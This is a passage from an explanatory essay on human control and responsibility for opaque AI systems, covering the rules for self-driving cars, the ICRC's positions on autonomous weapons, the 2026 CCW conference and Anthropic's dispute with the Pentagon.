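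- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the system or approve each action. An emergency brake that works without supervision can meet both if it reliably stops for people and its designers know when it won't. A supervisor with a stop button may not have meaningful control if the system responds to the wrong things and the supervisor doesn't know it.

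Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how the conditions apply to road traffic. A car should wait at a stopped school bus because children may be crossing. By Waymo's account, some cars stopped and then drove on because an older feature treated the waiting car as an obstruction. Not blocking a bus is a good reason to move in other situations, but here it took priority over the children's safety, so tracking failed. Opacity makes such a failure hard to detect in advance, because a network that stops for children and one that stops because other cars have stopped will behave the same way until a test distinguishes them.

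Tracing failed too when Waymo released the software. Its engineers presumably understood parts of the system, but nobody seems to have understood how the new predictions would affect the feature that keeps cars from blocking buses. Once the engineers had identified the fault, Waymo knew that cars without the fix might pass a stopped school bus. Keeping those cars on the road was then an ordinary decision that the company could answer for.

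The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives a military example in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026). An autonomous weapon searches for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Attacking such a truck may be justified while soldiers are using it, but the weapon responds to the truck's shape and could strike a similar one full of fleeing civilians. Tracking therefore fails, whatever software the weapon runs on.

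Whether responsibility can be traced to the commander depends on the software. If the weapon compares trucks with a short list of measurements, the commander can see that civilian trucks will also match, and is plainly responsible for launching it near a road full of refugees. If it instead uses a network trained on photographs, the commander may believe that it can tell military trucks from civilian ones but have no way to check whether it is relying on mud or paint. This opacity gives the commander an excuse, unless it is already wrong to launch a weapon that one doesn't understand.

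Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not specify how much understanding is enough. Nobody understands a large network weight by weight. If knowing from testing where a system works and fails is enough, a taxi company in a familiar city could meet that standard. An army would find it much harder to meet, because the enemy will look for situations that the testers never tried.

### What road rules ask for

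Rules can require an explanation of a system's decisions, human oversight, evidence of safety, or limits on where people use the system. Rules for road traffic rely mostly on the last two.

| Rule | Explanation | Human oversight | Evidence of safety | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | Records of when the system was driving | Driver takes over on request | Audit and tests before approval | Certain roads, up to 130 km/h |
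| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Company must supply safety information; inspectors can investigate | Only for cars that need a "user-in-charge" | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Authorisation sets places and conditions |
| US federal practice | Crash reports | No general requirement | Company certifies its own vehicles | Mostly left to the states |

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, lets a car drive itself in its lane. If the car needs the driver to take over, it normally has to allow at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation requires the car to avoid only those collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving systems in general. They would require the maker to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe,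 to let auditors examine how the company manages safety, and to report problems that occur in use.

The British Act also makes the person in the driver's seat immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while it is driving itself. A company that the government has authorised must instead make sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. This arrangement resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque, since the company accepts responsibility in advance for actions it can't individually foresee.

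The Act makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. This may be more useful than requiring the company to explain the network, because the company can report a failed test even if nobody knows why the car failed. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve driving software before a company uses it. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to deal with faults that appear later. States decide whether to require permits, and California does, so it could suspend Cruise's.

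The EU's AI Act goes further towards requiring explanation. For high-risk systems, it requires documentation that helps users interpret the output, and oversight by people who know about automation bias and can stop the system. However, under Article 2, most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars. The European Commission must instead take them into account when it writes rules under the EU's vehicle approval law. Some adaptation is sensible, since a driverless taxi has nobody on board to interpret its output.

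None of these road rules requires a company, before its car may drive, to show how the network reaches decisions. They treat opacity roughly as London did in medicine. Because a new release can contain a fault, safety depends heavily on whether regulators act quickly on what they learn after it is in use.

### What the law of war asks for

The law of war requires people to make judgements that depend on knowing what a weapon will do, although it contains no general duty to explain how the weapon works. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

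The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, place or time of a strike. The ICRC therefore argues that each attack legally begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike that could follow will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Let r be the number of civilian trucks per square kilometre per hour that would trigger the weapon, A the area it searches and T the time it is active. If the trucks turn up at random, then

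chance of at least one wrong trigger = 1 − e^(−rAT)

Suppose r is 0.01 (an invented figure). A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour has about a 10% chance of finding such a truck. If it searches 100 square kilometres for five hours, the chance rises to over 99%. Limits on area and time can therefore protect civilians without any change to the software. They also help the user judge proportionality, which requires predicting who will be near the target and how much military advantage its destruction will bring.

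Distinction is hardest when the targets are people. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft. A soldier who lays down a rifle may look to a sensor like one who is about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. By contrast, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and is unlikely to become a civilian object before the weapon arrives.

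### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In May 2021, it had already asked states to rule out unpredictable ones, according to its *Autonomous weapons*. It argues that existing law already prohibits some opaque weapons, because a user who can't anticipate what a weapon will hit is in effect "blind firing". It is most concerned about weapons that continue to learn after launch and swarms that may develop unexpected behaviour as a group.

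The argument is convincing about prediction but weaker about explanation. An anti-personnel mine is easy to explain, but it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. If thorough tests showed that a network attacked only warships in an area with no other vessels, its effects could be predictable even though nobody could read its weights. Explanation matters legally when it helps people predict how the weapon will behave in conditions they haven't tested.

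The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on time and area and a person able to intervene. It says most current practice is already close to this, as armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually with human supervision. The ICRC (2019) had earlier pointed out that industry standards for self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots set strict requirements for supervision, predictability and operating conditions, and it seems reasonable to expect limits on weapons to be at least as strict.

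The US Department of Defense relies on testing and internal approval instead of a ban. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may mean that nobody approves the individual strike. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review many new systems before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

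Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to the police or another civilian customer would have to follow the Act for that use.

### The Geneva conference

States have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. A July draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for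 negotiations, but objected that it would still allow autonomous weapons to target people.

The treaty's review conference in November had to decide whether to start those negotiations. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Because the conference works by consensus, any state could block the plan. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the proposed text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

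The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The opponents have different reasons. The United States prefers voluntary rules. Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate added that references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon.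 It also insisted that the report should not make anyone share source code or training data.

The ICRC agrees with Russia that existing law applies, and argues that this law already forbids some autonomous weapons. The dispute is whether general principles are clear enough for engineers and commanders to follow. The principle of proportionality doesn't give engineers a limit on how many hours a drone may search, but a treaty could set one. Türkiye's objection raises a practical problem for any such treaty, because outsiders can't easily verify that a weapon is explainable or traceable if its maker keeps the code and data secret. They could more easily check some limits on use, such as a ban on anti-personnel weapons, although a software update might turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people.

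Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. They would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind those two states either. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support negotiating a binding instrument or are open to it, according to JURIST. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, Asia Times reports.

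Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Lavender and Maven. The ICRC's definition of such weapons excludes software that recommends targets to people, because a person still decides whether to attack. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, notes that since 2023 policymakers have paid more attention to military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

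A developer can also try to limit how an army uses its system. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials held that the law already set the limits and a supplier should not add its own. After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

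In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

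The Pentagon and Anthropic each have a reasonable point about responsibility. Elected governments, unlike private companies, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. By Sparrow's reasoning, a developer that warns the army about a weakness passes responsibility to whoever uses the system anyway, so the Pentagon would have had to answer for any failure Anthropic had warned about.

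The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This worry also stems partly from opacity, because an army can take apart a rifle it buys but can't read a model's weights to find out whether the supplier has changed how the model will behave in a war.
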